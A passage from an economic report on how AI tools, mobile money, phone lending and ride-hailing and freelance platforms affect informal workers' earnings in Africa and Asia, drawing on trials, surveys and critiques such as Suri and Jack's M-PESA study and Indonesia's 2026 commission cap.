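Data costs matter less for a few lines of text than for photographs, long voice messages or video. Paying for the service itself is a larger problem. Owners in the Kenyan trial used the AI tool for free, and the World Bank puts the cost of AI farm advice at less than $1 per conversation. Even 10 cents would be too much for someone who makes $15 a month and wants to ask a question every day, so the poorest users will probably depend on a government, a charity or a company with something to sell them. A fertiliser company, for example, may want the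 advice to encourage farmers to buy more fertiliser.

Early findings in Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, suggest that voice is especially important for farmers with less schooling, and that women benefit when other women or farmers they know introduce them to the tool. Developers train AI models mostly on text in a few languages, so speakers of smaller languages may get worse answers or have to ask in a second language. Better models should reduce this problem, but a speech system still needs recordings of how people in a particular district talk. Some farmers will also want a person to show them how the tool works. Rwanda sent digital ambassadors to 12 districts for this purpose and trained nearly 42,000 people.

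### When everyone has the same tool

The 322 Kenyan owners with the adviser were spread across the country, so few of them probably competed with one another. One owner's gain could have come partly at the expense of a neighbour without the tool, and the trial would not have measured that loss. If every food stall beside the minibus terminus had the same adviser, many would get the suggestion to start a loyalty scheme, which was among its most common. Each stall would pay for its scheme, but few would win many customers from the others.

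AI may also bring in new competitors by making it easier to start a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of new small firms rose faster in areas with more AI expertise, by about eight extra firms per area each quarter, while fewer large firms opened. The study was not a trial, so other differences between the areas may explain part of the rise. But the finding fits the idea that cheap advice helps newcomers as well as existing sellers.

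Some gains remain even when everyone has the tool. If all the stalls waste less food, their costs fall, and competition leads them to pass part of the saving on to customers, many of whom are informal workers.

A trial in scattered villages can show that advice increases farmers' harvests, but if a whole region grows more maize, the price may fall unless traders can sell the extra elsewhere. Farmers who sell most of their crop would then lose part of the gain, while families who eat what they grow would keep nearly all of it.

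## Studies of mobile money and phone-based credit

The trials of AI tools lasted months, which is too short to show whether a tool changes how people earn a living. Mobile money, an account that people hold with a phone company or similar provider and use by phone, has been studied for longer. Kenya's service, M-PESA, opened in 2007, and economists followed households there for six years. Lenders have since begun offering small, instant loans through the service.

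### How it works without a bank

A market trader can open a mobile money account with a SIM card and an identity document. To deposit money, she gives cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, who transfers the same amount of electronic money from his account to hers. She can send it from her phone to a supplier, who can spend it or exchange it for cash at another agent. Her business doesn't need to be registered, because the account belongs to her personally.

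It also works on a basic phone without internet. She pays a fee when she uses the service, which suits people with irregular earnings, though small sums are expensive to move. Aggarwal, Brailovskaya and Robinson, in *Cashing In (and Out)*, put the average withdrawal fee in Malawi at about 5 percent, and at 10 percent or more for the smallest amounts. The alternatives were often worse. Bus drivers in Mozambique typically charged 20 percent to carry money to a village and did not always deliver it, according to Batista and Vicente (2021), in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*

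M-PESA's first customers were better off than most Kenyans, but poorer people soon followed, according to the World Bank. By 2014 Kenya had 110,000 agents, compared with about 2,600 cash machines. Few other countries have matched this. *Mobile Money*, a research review by Suri, Aker and colleagues (2023), concludes that use of mobile money is still mostly limited outside the countries where it has done best.

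### Help after a bad month

Many informal workers rely on relatives when something goes wrong. *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) studied 2,282 Kenyan households between 2008 and 2010, while the share using the mobile money service M-PESA rose from 43 to 70 percent. A setback such as an illness cut consumption by 7 percent in households that did not use M-PESA and had no detectable effect in those that did. Users received more money from relatives and friends, and from a wider range of them.

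M-PESA users were richer and better educated than other Kenyans and might have coped better without it. Jack and Suri therefore compared the same households over time, and also used the spread of agents, which individual households did not control. Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, reran their code, then wrote new code from the paper's description, and got nearly the same results both times. The results also held when she compared users only with similar non-users. These checks make a calculation error unlikely, but they cannot rule out differences that the survey didn't measure, such as having a brother in Nairobi who is willing to send money.

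### Poverty and women's work

The same two economists then looked at the longer run. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, used five rounds of surveys, the last in 2014. They did not compare users with non-users, because by then almost every household used M-PESA. They compared households that had gained many agents nearby in the early years with households that had gained few:

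Y = a + b × ΔA + controls + location effect

Y is an outcome in 2014, such as consumption per person, and ΔA is the change between 2008 and 2010 in the number of agents within a kilometre of the home. The coefficient b is the effect of one extra agent. The location effect limits the comparison to households in the same administrative area, which averages about 3,000 households. Suri and Jack left out agents who arrived after 2010 because companies may by then have been choosing places where demand was growing.

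| Effect of one extra agent nearby | All households | Households headed by women |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +3.1% |
| Growth in consumption per person, 2008 to 2014 | −0.3% (could be chance) | +1.4% |
| Share living on less than $1.25 a day | −0.7 points | −1.5 points |

Among households headed by women, those that gained six M-PESA agents consumed about 18.5 percent more per person than those that gained none. Suri and Jack scaled up their estimates to the whole country and concluded that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all households, out of extreme poverty and had led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation.

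These two totals became famous, but the evidence for them is uneven. The second row of the table accounts for how much each household consumed at the start, and there only households headed by women gained. Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, suggests that M-PESA may have moved money from households headed by men to relatives in households headed by women. The women's households would be better off, but Kenya as a whole might be no richer.

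The evidence on women's work is weaker still. Six extra agents raised the share of women whose main work was business or sales by about 1.8 percentage points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Suri and Jack corrected for testing many outcomes. The fall of about 3 points in the share whose main work was farming remained significant. The evidence that women left farming is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became traders.

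The sample was also more urban than Kenya as a whole. The researchers dropped Nairobi after 2011, and by 2014 they had lost 35 percent of the households elsewhere. Their main results on consumption and poverty held up when they adjusted for the missing households.

### The critique

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, rejected the claim about poverty. Their objection that matters most for informal workers is that a woman who opens a stall takes customers from existing stalls. They add that many such businesses soon fail, and cite a Kenyan survey in which almost 46 percent of small firms closed within a year.

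The study already reflects some of these failures. If a woman in the survey opened a stall and lost her savings, her household's low consumption in 2014 would have lowered the average. Sales lost by her neighbours are a bigger problem. If those neighbours had gained few agents, they were in the comparison group, and their losses would make M-PESA look more beneficial than it was. The national total could then be too high even if every household answered accurately.

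Bateman and colleagues also argue that the study ignores debt. M-PESA made it easy to borrow through M-Shwari, a savings and loan service with more than 15 million accounts, and some young Kenyans borrowed to gamble. Borrowing can raise a household's consumption for a while, so higher consumption does not prove that the household is better off. The study's last survey was in 2014, when phone loans were still fairly new.

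The critics' objection that the study had no control group is weaker, because households that gained few agents nearby served as one. They also suspect that agents went to richer places. Suri and Jack had tested for this and found that the early spread of agents was largely unrelated to how well off households were beforehand. But Gubbins notes that agents increased faster where more people already had bank accounts, so this second objection has some force.

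Another complaint is that the profits go to shareholders, many of them foreign. Safaricom, the phone company behind M-PESA, made a profit of about $620 million in the year to March 2019, although less than a third of its revenue came from M-PESA and the Kenyan government owned 35 percent of the company. Large profits suggest that fees could have been lower, but they do not show that customers lost out, since many were paying more to send money before M-PESA.

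A column in Business Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, defended Suri and Jack, arguing that their work had passed peer review and that no serious study had contradicted it. Neither point addresses the neighbours' lost sales. Randomised trials are a better test of whether mobile money agents cause the gains.

### What happened in randomised trials

The largest of these trials, reported in *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households* (Wieser, Bruhn and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned half of 658 areas in poor, remote northern Uganda to receive agents from the phone company Airtel. A 2018 survey of about 9,000 households found no increase in mobile money use, savings or money from relatives, and no reliable effect on self-employment.

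Only 35 percent of the chosen areas got an agent, so the trial would show only about a third of any effect an agent had. But few people in the region had much use for an agent. Only 28 percent of households owned a phone, and 15 percent received money from outside the household. According to VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023), the most common reason people gave for not using the service was that they did not have enough money.

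Bruhn and Wieser (2019) had earlier reported, in the same trial's registry entry, that the agents raised non-farm self-employment from 3.4 to 6.4 percent in the more remote areas. The later analysis does not support this. Early results from AI trials could change in the same way.

Batista and Vicente ran a mobile money trial in 102 villages in southern Mozambique, where many families had a member working elsewhere. Half the villages got an agent, along with community theatre and meetings to explain the service. Some of their residents also got help opening accounts and free money to try them with. About 76 percent of those residents used the service within a year. Families went hungry less often and kept up their consumption after floods, mainly because relatives sent more money. Business activity did not grow. Farming declined and more people moved away, probably because it had become easier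 to support a family from a distance.

The agents in northern Uganda arrived without any such campaign. A trial in Bangladesh also combined mobile money with training, for poor rural families with relatives in the city. The combination raised rural consumption and reduced poverty. In these trials, mobile money helped people who had someone to send them money and were shown how to use it.

Aggarwal and colleagues studied 480 small business owners in Blantyre, Malawi, and gave two-thirds of them a mobile money account, training and refunds of withdrawal fees. These owners used the accounts mostly to save, depositing an average of $90 over about ten months, when a typical day's profit was $2.50. They then worked less in their businesses and more on their farms, and business profits fell. Their total spending may have risen, so they were not necessarily worse off, but measuring only the businesses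 would have made the accounts look like a failure.

### Loans that relatives cannot see

Some women struggle to invest in a business because relatives ask for the money. In *Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money*, Riley (2024) tested whether mobile money accounts could help 3,000 Ugandan women borrowing from the lender BRAC. A third received their loan in cash, a third received it in cash and were also given a mobile money account, and a third had it paid straight into a mobile money account.

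After eight months, women whose loan went into the account had 15 percent higher profits and 11 percent more business capital than those paid in cash. An account alone made no clear difference. The effect was largest for women who had reported pressure to share money at home, which suggests that privacy mattered.

*A Comment on "Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money"* (Fiala, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data. Riley had planned to sort the women into closely matched groups before assigning loans by lottery, but the comment found that more than 87 percent ended up in groups that were not matched as described. One matching measure came from a game about hiding money from a husband, although about a third of the women were unmarried. Poor matching need not bias the results if the lottery was fair, but the published account does not explain how most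 of the women were assigned.

The comment weakens Riley's explanation more than the profit result. Riley combined equipment and stock into one measure of capital, although her original plan listed them separately. When the two are analyzed separately, only equipment clearly increased, while the extra effect for women under family pressure was clear only for stock. The higher profits may be real, but it is less certain that they came from hiding the money.

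### How phone lenders choose borrowers

A street trader has no payslip or bank statement to show a lender, but her phone leaves a record. A lender can see how often she tops up, how much she keeps in her account, how regularly customers pay her and how long she has had her number. It trains a model on past borrowers' phone records and repayments, then uses it to estimate the chance that she will repay. A typical lender then offers a very small loan for a few weeks and raises the limit if she pays it back.

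In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2020), Björkegren and Grissen used call records from a South American phone company to predict whether customers would repay credit. The fifth of customers their model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth rated safest. The method worked about as well for people with no credit history, whom an ordinary credit bureau cannot score.

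Default matters to safe borrowers because they pay for it. If a lender has no other costs and never recovers a bad loan, the fee it needs to break even is

fee = 1 ÷ (1 − d) − 1

where d is the share of loans that borrowers never repay.

| Loans never repaid | Fee needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1% |
| 7% | 7.5% |
| 12% | 13.6% |
| 31% | 44.9% |

M-Shwari's standard fee has been 7.5 percent for a 30-day loan. A trader who borrows 400 shillings to buy a T-shirt that she sells for 500 pays 30 shillings and keeps 70 if it sells within the month. If she has to renew the loan twice, the fees come to 90 shillings and she keeps only 10. A loan like this can work for fast-selling stock, but usually not for a sewing machine that takes a year to pay for itself.

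### Whether phone loans help

*Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) compared Kenyans whose credit scores were just above the cut-off for an M-Shwari loan with those just below it. People near the cut-off are similar, so differences between the groups are probably due to the loans. Those who qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback, and they did not borrow less elsewhere.

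In Nigeria, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with a lender that approved some applicants at random, whatever their credit score. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* reports that borrowers felt better about their lives roughly three months later. It rules out large effects on income or spending in either direction. Fears of widespread ruin and hopes that quick loans will make small businesses grow therefore both look exaggerated, though three months may be too short for a debt spiral to appear.

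Default on digital loans is common. In surveys by CGAP, a research group that promotes financial services for poor people, 12 percent of digital borrowers in Kenya and 31 percent in Tanzania said they had defaulted at some point. Fast delivery of loans may contribute. *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, by Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, reports that default fell by 21 percent when a Mexican lender's loans took 20 hours to arrive instead of 10. A short delay may give people time to reconsider, and would do little harm to honest borrowers.

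Better information alone may not reduce borrowing. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson taught phone-loan customers about the loan terms by phone. Customers understood the loans better and wanted more of them. The study found no sign that the loans harmed borrowers' finances.

### What newer AI changes

Lenders were using machine learning to score borrowers from phone records long before chatbots, and all these studies tested that older kind of scoring. The main change by 2026 is that AI models can interpret photographs of handwritten ledgers, supplier receipts and recorded conversations about the week's sales. This could help a trader who deals mostly in cash and whose phone record makes her business look smaller than it is.

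AI makes it easy to fake a convincing ledger, so lenders have good reason to prefer payment records held by a phone company, which a borrower cannot easily alter. Privacy rules give them another reason. In 2023 Google barred loan apps in its store from reading users' contacts and photographs, after some lenders had used contact lists to shame people who fell behind on repayments.

More accurate scoring could lower fees. If it cut unpaid loans from 12 to 7 percent, the break-even fee would fall from 13.6 to 7.5 percent, though borrowers would benefit only if lenders had to compete for them. More accurate scoring would also lead lenders to turn some people away. A repayment score doesn't reflect how the borrower found the money, so a tailor who sells her sewing machine to clear a debt would still be rated a good customer.

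### When governments tax the record

Mobile money gives tax authorities a rare view of informal trade, and several African governments have taxed it. In July 2018 Uganda introduced a 1 percent tax that could be charged on the same money when it was received and again when it was withdrawn. After protests and a sharp drop in use, parliament cut the rate to 0.5 percent within months and limited the tax to withdrawals. Tanzania added a levy of up to 10,000 shillings per transaction in July 2021, on top of the provider's fee, and reduced it by 30 percent that September.

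Ghana introduced a 1.5 percent levy on electronic transfers in May 2022, with the first 100 cedis a day exempt. A trader who sent 400 cedis to an unregistered wholesaler and resold the goods for 500 would pay 4.50 cedis, or 4.5 percent of her 100-cedi profit before rent and transport. She could avoid the levy by paying in cash. The levy raised about a tenth of the original forecast in its first year. Ghana lowered the rate to 1 percent in 2023 and abolished the levy in 2025.

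Payments to businesses registered for tax were exempt from Ghana's levy on mobile payments, which gave traders some reason to register. But an unregistered seller could avoid the levy far more easily by asking for cash. The value of mobile payments recovered later in 2022, although inflation of more than 50 percent accounts for part of that. Many people were probably willing to pay the levy to send money over a long distance, where cash is a poor substitute, but cash is easy to use at a market stall.

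Returning to cash also shortens the transaction record that lenders use, so a trader who avoids the tax may find it harder to borrow. Kenya charges a duty on the provider's fee, which discourages use less. If the fee is 1 percent of a transfer and the duty is 15 percent of the fee, the duty is 0.15 percent of the amount sent.

### Whether AI would follow the same path

M-PESA and AI both reach informal workers through a phone, but M-PESA's success is a better guide to how fast AI might spread among them than to how much it would help them.

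Mobile money needs local agents because customers have to exchange cash for electronic money and back. An AI tool handles no cash, so it could reach a village as soon as the village has smartphones and a signal, or sooner if it works over ordinary phone calls. But agents also explained the service, and in northern Uganda even their arrival was not enough. An AI company that skips the agents saves money but still needs someone to show farmers what the tool is for.

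A mobile money account is more useful when relatives, suppliers and customers have one too, which helped M-PESA grow quickly once it had enough users. A trader can use an AI adviser even if nobody else does, so AI does not need to build up a base of users first. But if her neighbours also use one, that does little to help her and may take sales from her.

Sending mobile money takes a few steps, and the user can see at once whether it worked. Business advice is harder to judge, and in the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser, the weaker owners did worse with it than without it. Mobile money also takes some skill. Aggarwal and colleagues excluded people who could not read, about a fifth of the business owners they had listed, and still trained the rest. Spoken AI could help people who cannot read without making it any easier for them to judge business advice, such as whether a product will sell.

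Rivals to M-PESA had to build their own agent networks or get access to Safaricom's, which helped Safaricom keep its fees high. Agents can also overcharge. According to VoxDev's *mobile money* page, a cheap programme to make prices clearer reduced misconduct by vendors in Ghana. AI has more suppliers, and its price has fallen steeply. But an informal worker may still reach it through one phone company that sells her mobile internet service, holds her payment record and runs the wallet in which the assistant appears. That company could charge for access even if the AI cost almost nothing.

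Mobile money and AI also help in different ways. The best-supported benefit of mobile money is that relatives can send help quickly after an illness or a flood, and the trials found little growth in businesses. AI can advise a sick trader on treatment or help her ask for a loan, but it does not give her relatives who can send money. Its benefits would have to come mainly from better decisions or faster work, while the main benefit of mobile money did not depend on either.

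## Studies of ride-hailing, delivery and online freelance platforms

Unlike a mobile money company, which records a trader's payments but doesn't run her business, a ride-hailing company finds its drivers' customers, sets their fares and can remove them from the app. IDinsight's *Economic lives of digital platform gig workers* dates the boom in Indonesian motorcycle taxi apps to 2015, so software has managed some drivers there for about a decade. Studies of these drivers, and of similar drivers in India and Kenya, provide some of the best evidence on how automated management affects informal workers' pay.

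The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people earn money through labour platforms. Human Rights Watch cites the upper figure.

### How the software manages a driver

A driver signs up with a phone, identity papers and a vehicle. While he is online, the software tracks his location, and when a passenger requests a ride, it offers the job to a nearby driver, though distance is not always the only factor. Indonesian platforms also rank drivers by completed orders, customer ratings and whether they have bought the company's jacket and helmet, according to *Platform Commission Caps Are Not Enough* (2026), an article from WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data.

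The software also sets the fare. Many platforms use dynamic pricing, which raises fares when requests outnumber drivers in an area, but drivers do not necessarily receive the extra money. WageIndicator describes an Oxford study of 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom and their 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, passengers paid more, drivers waited longer, and drivers' hourly earnings after inflation fell from just over £22 to just over £19.

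In May 2026 a passenger in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, paid 24,000 rupiah ($1.35) for a late-night motorcycle ride. Of that, 1,000 rupiah went to insurance and 3,500 to an app service fee, leaving a trip fare of 19,500. The platform deducted a 20 percent commission from the fare, and the driver received 15,600 rupiah, or 65 percent of what the passenger paid.

After the trip, the passenger rates the driver. Poor ratings, cancelled trips or suspected fraud can lead the platform to suspend the driver's account, and the driver then loses his income and reputation. Platforms can also apply milder pressure. In late 2025, Indonesian apps began selling drivers optional bundles of commission-free orders, but drivers told WageIndicator that anyone who refused to buy them got few or no orders. They could not verify this because the companies don't publish how they allocate work.

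The platform logs every trip, payment and rating, which is a fuller record than almost any other informal worker has. Lenders can use the log to decide on loans, but it belongs to the company, and it does not bring drivers sick pay or a pension because the company treats them as "partners" and not employees. In Kenya, drivers on one motorcycle platform still have better cover than most informal workers. IDinsight's *Unveiling the driving gig economy* reports that 47 percent belong to the public health insurance fund and 45 percent contribute to the national pension fund, against 10 to 20 percent in the wider informal sector.

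### A driver's day

In December 2025 the Institute for Demographic and Affluence Studies (IDEAS), an Indonesian think tank, surveyed 1,018 motorcycle drivers in 67 cities and districts. WageIndicator gives the average day's costs and the takings left after commission. The table shows the fares calculated from those figures, then the same day under the 8 percent commission that Indonesia introduced in July 2026.

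| Rupiah a day | 20% commission | 8% commission |
|---|---|---|
| Trip fares | 157,900 | 157,900 |
| Commission | −31,600 | −12,600 |
| Driver receives | 126,300 | 145,300 |
| Fuel, food, water, mobile data, oil, maintenance | −65,700 | −65,700 |
| Left for the driver | 60,600 ($3.40) | 79,600 ($4.50) |

Unpaid waiting takes up much of the day. If a typical fare is the 19,500 rupiah of the Yogyakarta trip, the driver carries about eight passengers a day. At half an hour each, including the ride to the pick-up point, that is four hours of paid work. About half of the drivers in the survey work 9 to 12 hours a day. On a ten-hour day, the driver would wait for six hours and clear about 6,000 rupiah (34 cents) an hour.

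The list of costs leaves out rent and loan payments for the motorcycle, which many drivers make. In the Kenyan study, 64 percent of drivers were renting their motorcycles or still paying off loans on them, and most of them had skipped essentials such as food or rent to keep up with the payments. In India, about half of the platform workers who already owned a phone or vehicle when they joined had borrowed to buy it, and nearly a third of the borrowers had missed a repayment, according to IDR's *What the data reveals about India's gig workers*.

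*Operational costs cut Indonesia's ride-hailing drivers income to just $95* (Suhartadi, 2026) reports from the same IDEAS survey that drivers' monthly income after costs fell from 2.9 million rupiah in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. WageIndicator estimates higher daily costs, so its 2025 figure is 1.51 million. Income fell mostly because drivers were getting fewer trips or lower fares. Daily takings fell by 42,000 rupiah while daily costs rose by 5,000, although the article blames rising costs.

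A car costs more to run. TechCabal, an African technology news site, gives the example of a 25-kilometre trip in Kenya with a fare of 1,000 shillings. After fuel, an 18 percent commission and the tax on that commission, the driver keeps 569 shillings. At the April 2026 Nairobi petrol price of 197.60 shillings a litre, given in allAfrica's *Kenya*, he would keep about 544. If he then has to drive back without a passenger, he would keep about 297, before any rent. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Power of Algorithms in Online Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2026) opens with an Indonesian driver who had spent ten months sleeping in the car he was still paying off.

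### Driving compared with other work

Whether this is a bad job depends on what else drivers could do. For *Platform Work*, Adhvaryu, Atela and colleagues (2026) surveyed two-wheeler drivers on one leading platform in each of three countries. In India and Kenya, they combined the drivers' answers with the platforms' records.

| | India | Indonesia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active drivers surveyed | 2,547 | 3,006 | 989 |
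| Share of those contacted who responded | 18% | 45% | 14% |
| Earnings that go on operating costs | 33% | 38% | 57% |
| Former drivers who earn more since leaving | 51% | 57% | 30% |

After costs, drivers earned about as much per hour as people in low-skilled or casual jobs, or less. They earned more per month because they worked so many hours. Indonesian drivers averaged about 76 hours a week. The platform's main benefit for these drivers was the chance to work longer, since a driver can usually earn more by staying online, whereas a tailor with few customers cannot earn more by keeping her stall open later.

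In Kenya, whether motorcycle drivers earn more than people in similar jobs depends on the months surveyed. IDinsight found that full-time drivers netted 102 shillings an hour, or 20,621 a month, in the busy season of November and December 2024, slightly more than similar jobs paid. Over the longer period from July to December, they netted only 46.5 shillings an hour, or 9,368 a month, while similar jobs paid at least 15,201. Gross hourly earnings were 43 percent lower over the longer period and net hourly earnings were 54 percent lower. Net earnings probably fell more because rent and loan repayments stay the same in slow months.

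Drivers who left platforms in India and Indonesia mostly did so for full-time jobs, while many in Kenya were forced out. Of 193 former drivers IDinsight interviewed there, 44 percent had stopped after the app suspended them, often with no clear way to dispute the decision. Most of the 193 went on to earn less.

Platform workers can earn different amounts even when the software applies the same rules to everyone. In India, women earned 6.3 percent less per hour than men who worked in the same neighbourhood, week and time of day, possibly because they took shorter trips. In Indonesia, women earned 31 percent less than men after costs, and 62 percent of women reported discrimination from customers, such as cancelled orders. Still, for many women the alternative was no work. *Women in the Platform Economy* (Adhvaryu, Adiputri and colleagues, 2026) found that a disproportionate share of them had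 been unemployed before they joined.

Evidence from South Africa is more limited. Khusoko's *Kenya's Gig Economy* (2026) reports a survey by the ride-hailing company Bolt in which 30 percent of South African drivers and 25 percent of Nigerian drivers relied mainly on ride-hailing for their income, compared with 53 percent in Kenya. These figures measure how exposed drivers are to a change in the app's terms, but not how much they earn.

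### What the companies report

Platforms publish much more favorable figures. Tan (2026), chief executive of the Singapore-based ride-hailing and delivery company Grab, writes in *AI and the Informal Economy* that drivers' average earnings per online hour rose by 5.5 percent in 2025. He credits AI that predicts demand and directs drivers to the best place to wait. He also reports that 68 percent of Grab's borrowers that year were getting formal credit for the first time.

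Grab's earnings figure and the fall in the Indonesian survey could both be accurate. Grab averages across several countries, and drivers who were doing badly may have quit, which would raise the average among those who stayed. Grab's figure is for earnings per hour online, while the survey counted daily income from any app. If Grab means earnings before costs, and costs take 46 percent of takings as Suhartadi reports for Indonesia, a 12 percent rise in costs would cancel the gain. The credit figure is good evidence that platform records help people without a bank history borrow, but a first loan may leave a driver better or worse off.

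Bolt's publicity features its highest earners. Wanjala (2025), in *Ride-hailing boom*, reports that the company's top 50 Kenyan drivers earned about 213,000 shillings a month in the first half of 2025, including bonuses and before costs.

### Drivers who were there first

In Indonesia, the apps have largely absorbed the motorcycle drivers who used to wait for passengers on street corners, according to the economist Nakamura. Joining may have raised the earnings of many former street drivers elsewhere. In a survey of platform drivers in Kenya, 27 percent had been drivers before, and 78 percent of all those surveyed said they earned more than in their previous work. But the survey covered only people who had joined and stayed, so it missed those whom the change hurt most.

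Drivers who stay off the apps lose passengers who switch to them. *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared US cities before and after Uber arrived and found that the earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by about 10 percent relative to other cities, with no loss of taxi jobs. American taxi drivers had licences that kept competitors out. Motorcycle taxi drivers waiting on street corners in Jakarta had less protection but could join an app more easily.

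Easy entry also limits what governments can do for drivers. In 2019 Indonesia set minimum fares for motorcycle trips on the apps. A World Bank blog post on Nakamura's research reports that the fare floor did not raise drivers' earnings, either on average or for the lowest earners. Higher fares led to far more driving hours, from new drivers or longer shifts, and each hour became less productive. For example, if fares rise by 20 percent and drivers spend 20 percent more hours online to serve the same number of trips, their hourly earnings stay the same and they wait longer between trips.

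The same thing could happen if AI reduced formal hiring. Many drivers in India and Indonesia came from salaried formal jobs, and in all three countries about a third of those who left driving came back, often in an emergency. Driving is already a fallback for people who lose work, and a platform can sign up former clerks far faster than the number of passengers grows. The new drivers would earn some income, but all drivers would wait longer for passengers. Drivers are also less protected from new competitors than a tailor with regular customers, because the app assigns their passengers.

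Indonesia's new commission cap is a second test of whether rules can raise pay. Gojek's owner GoTo and Grab agreed to cut their commission on motorcycle trips from 20 to 8 percent starting 1 July 2026 (The Straits Times, *GoTo, Grab to cut driver commissions to 8% in Indonesia*, 2026). The cap does not cover car taxis (Purnama, *Potongan Aplikasi Ojol 8 Persen Tak Berlaku untuk Taksi Online*, 2026).

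If his total fares stayed the same, the average driver in the table would take home 31 percent more. But if the lower commission reduced those fares by 13 percent, he would receive no more than before. Fajar (2026), in *Komisi Ojol Dipangkas Jadi 8 Persen, Apa Bikin Pendapatan Pengemudi Tergerus?*, quotes Gigih Prihantono, an economist at Airlangga University, who argues that such a loss is likely. Of the old 20 percent commission, 6.5 percentage points had paid for discounts that attract passengers, and platforms have also reduced drivers' bonuses. The Prakarsa's *Behind the 8% Ojol Commission, There Are Risks Lurking for Drivers* warns that companies may make up the lost money on food and parcel delivery, where the cap doesn't apply.

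Early reports conflict. In the first days after the commission cut, drivers had not noticed any rise in income and fares had not changed, according to Jawa Pos' *Komisi Ojol Turun Jadi 8 Persen Mulai Berlaku* (2026). Less than two weeks after the cut, the minister for small businesses said 19 drivers' groups had told him that incomes had not fallen, as Shangbao Indonesia's *中小微企业部长称 8%抽成后网约车司机收入有所增加* (2026) reports. By November, a national drivers' association was among those complaining about lost promotions and incentives. The minister's conversations and the association's complaints are both weak evidence, and repeating the IDEAS survey would provide better evidence.

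### Online freelancers after ChatGPT

Drivers compete with other people in the same city, while online freelancers, who write, translate, design or program for clients anywhere, compete with workers worldwide and now with AI. Many of these freelancers are in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Kässi and Melia cite research finding that, even before ChatGPT, freelancers in poorer countries faced stiff competition and seldom found full-time work, although they could earn more than their national average.

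Three studies compare the types of work that ChatGPT could do with types it could not, before and after its release. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed individual freelancers on a large platform. Those in the most affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less, so pay per job fell too. A good track record did not protect freelancers, and the top ones may have lost the most.

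Clients' job postings fell much further. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that postings for writing and coding dropped 21 percent within eight months, relative to postings for work that needs manual skills. If the number of freelancers looking for work had stayed the same, 27 percent more people would have been competing for each posting. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid better.

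Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted freelance job postings into 116 skill groups. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, was 20 to 50 percent below its expected trend, and the shortfall was largest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Even in fields that AI had helped, clients wanted fewer beginners.

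The losses for beginners matter most in poorer countries. A new freelancer in Dhaka usually starts with short, cheap jobs because she needs reviews before clients will trust her with a long one. If AI does the short jobs, she cannot build the record she needs for better-paid work. More experienced freelancers could gain, since AI can correct their English and let them take on work they used to turn down.

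None of the three studies can separate freelancers who lost income for good from those who moved into other work, and all three cover AI far weaker than today's. In 2023 a client still had to prompt a chatbot and check its text. An agent that can complete a whole software project could take over some of the complex jobs that had become better paid. Most freelancers have no employer to pay severance, so those who lose clients would have to find local work, and driving is one of the easiest kinds to start.

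### Data labelling

AI also creates online work, because companies train models partly on examples that people have labelled, for instance by drawing boxes around cars in street photographs or marking violent text. *TIME* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling disturbing text for OpenAI. That was about 1.7 to 2.6 times what a Kenyan motorcycle driver cleared per hour in the busy season, but some of the workers said the material had traumatised them.

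Workers can also lose these jobs with little warning, as happened in 2024 when Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya. As models improve, companies probably need fewer people for simple labels and more specialists, such as doctors and programmers, to judge difficult answers. That would leave less of this work for people who have a phone or a cheap laptop but no specialist training.

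### Driverless taxis

By the end of 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had run hundreds of driverless cars in Wuhan since 2024. Press reports in 2024 put Baidu's lowest fares at 4 yuan (about 55 cents), against 18 yuan for an ordinary taxi, and a local taxi company asked the authorities to limit the service because its drivers were losing income. Baidu was subsidising those fares, so they are a poor guide to what a ride would cost once the company had to make a profit.

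Low earnings give drivers in Nairobi some protection from automation. Baidu priced its newest driverless car at about $28,000 in 2024. With a five-year loan at 15 percent, repayments would be about $8,350 a year, before electricity, repairs and the staff who help stuck cars remotely. A human driver at the Kenyan motorcyclists' busy-season rate of 102 shillings (about 77 cents) an hour would cost about $5,400 a year, even if people drove the vehicle for 20 hours a day, 350 days a year. The saving on the driver would not cover the loan, whereas at $20 an hour the same driving would cost $140,000. A motorcycle is also far cheaper to buy than a car.

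Driverless services will therefore probably arrive sooner in cities with higher wages and more car taxis than in cities where passengers ride on the back of a motorcycle. Cheaper driverless vehicles would narrow the gap. When it closes, drivers who borrowed to buy a vehicle would lose their income and still owe money on a vehicle that fewer people wanted to buy.

### Rules for platform work

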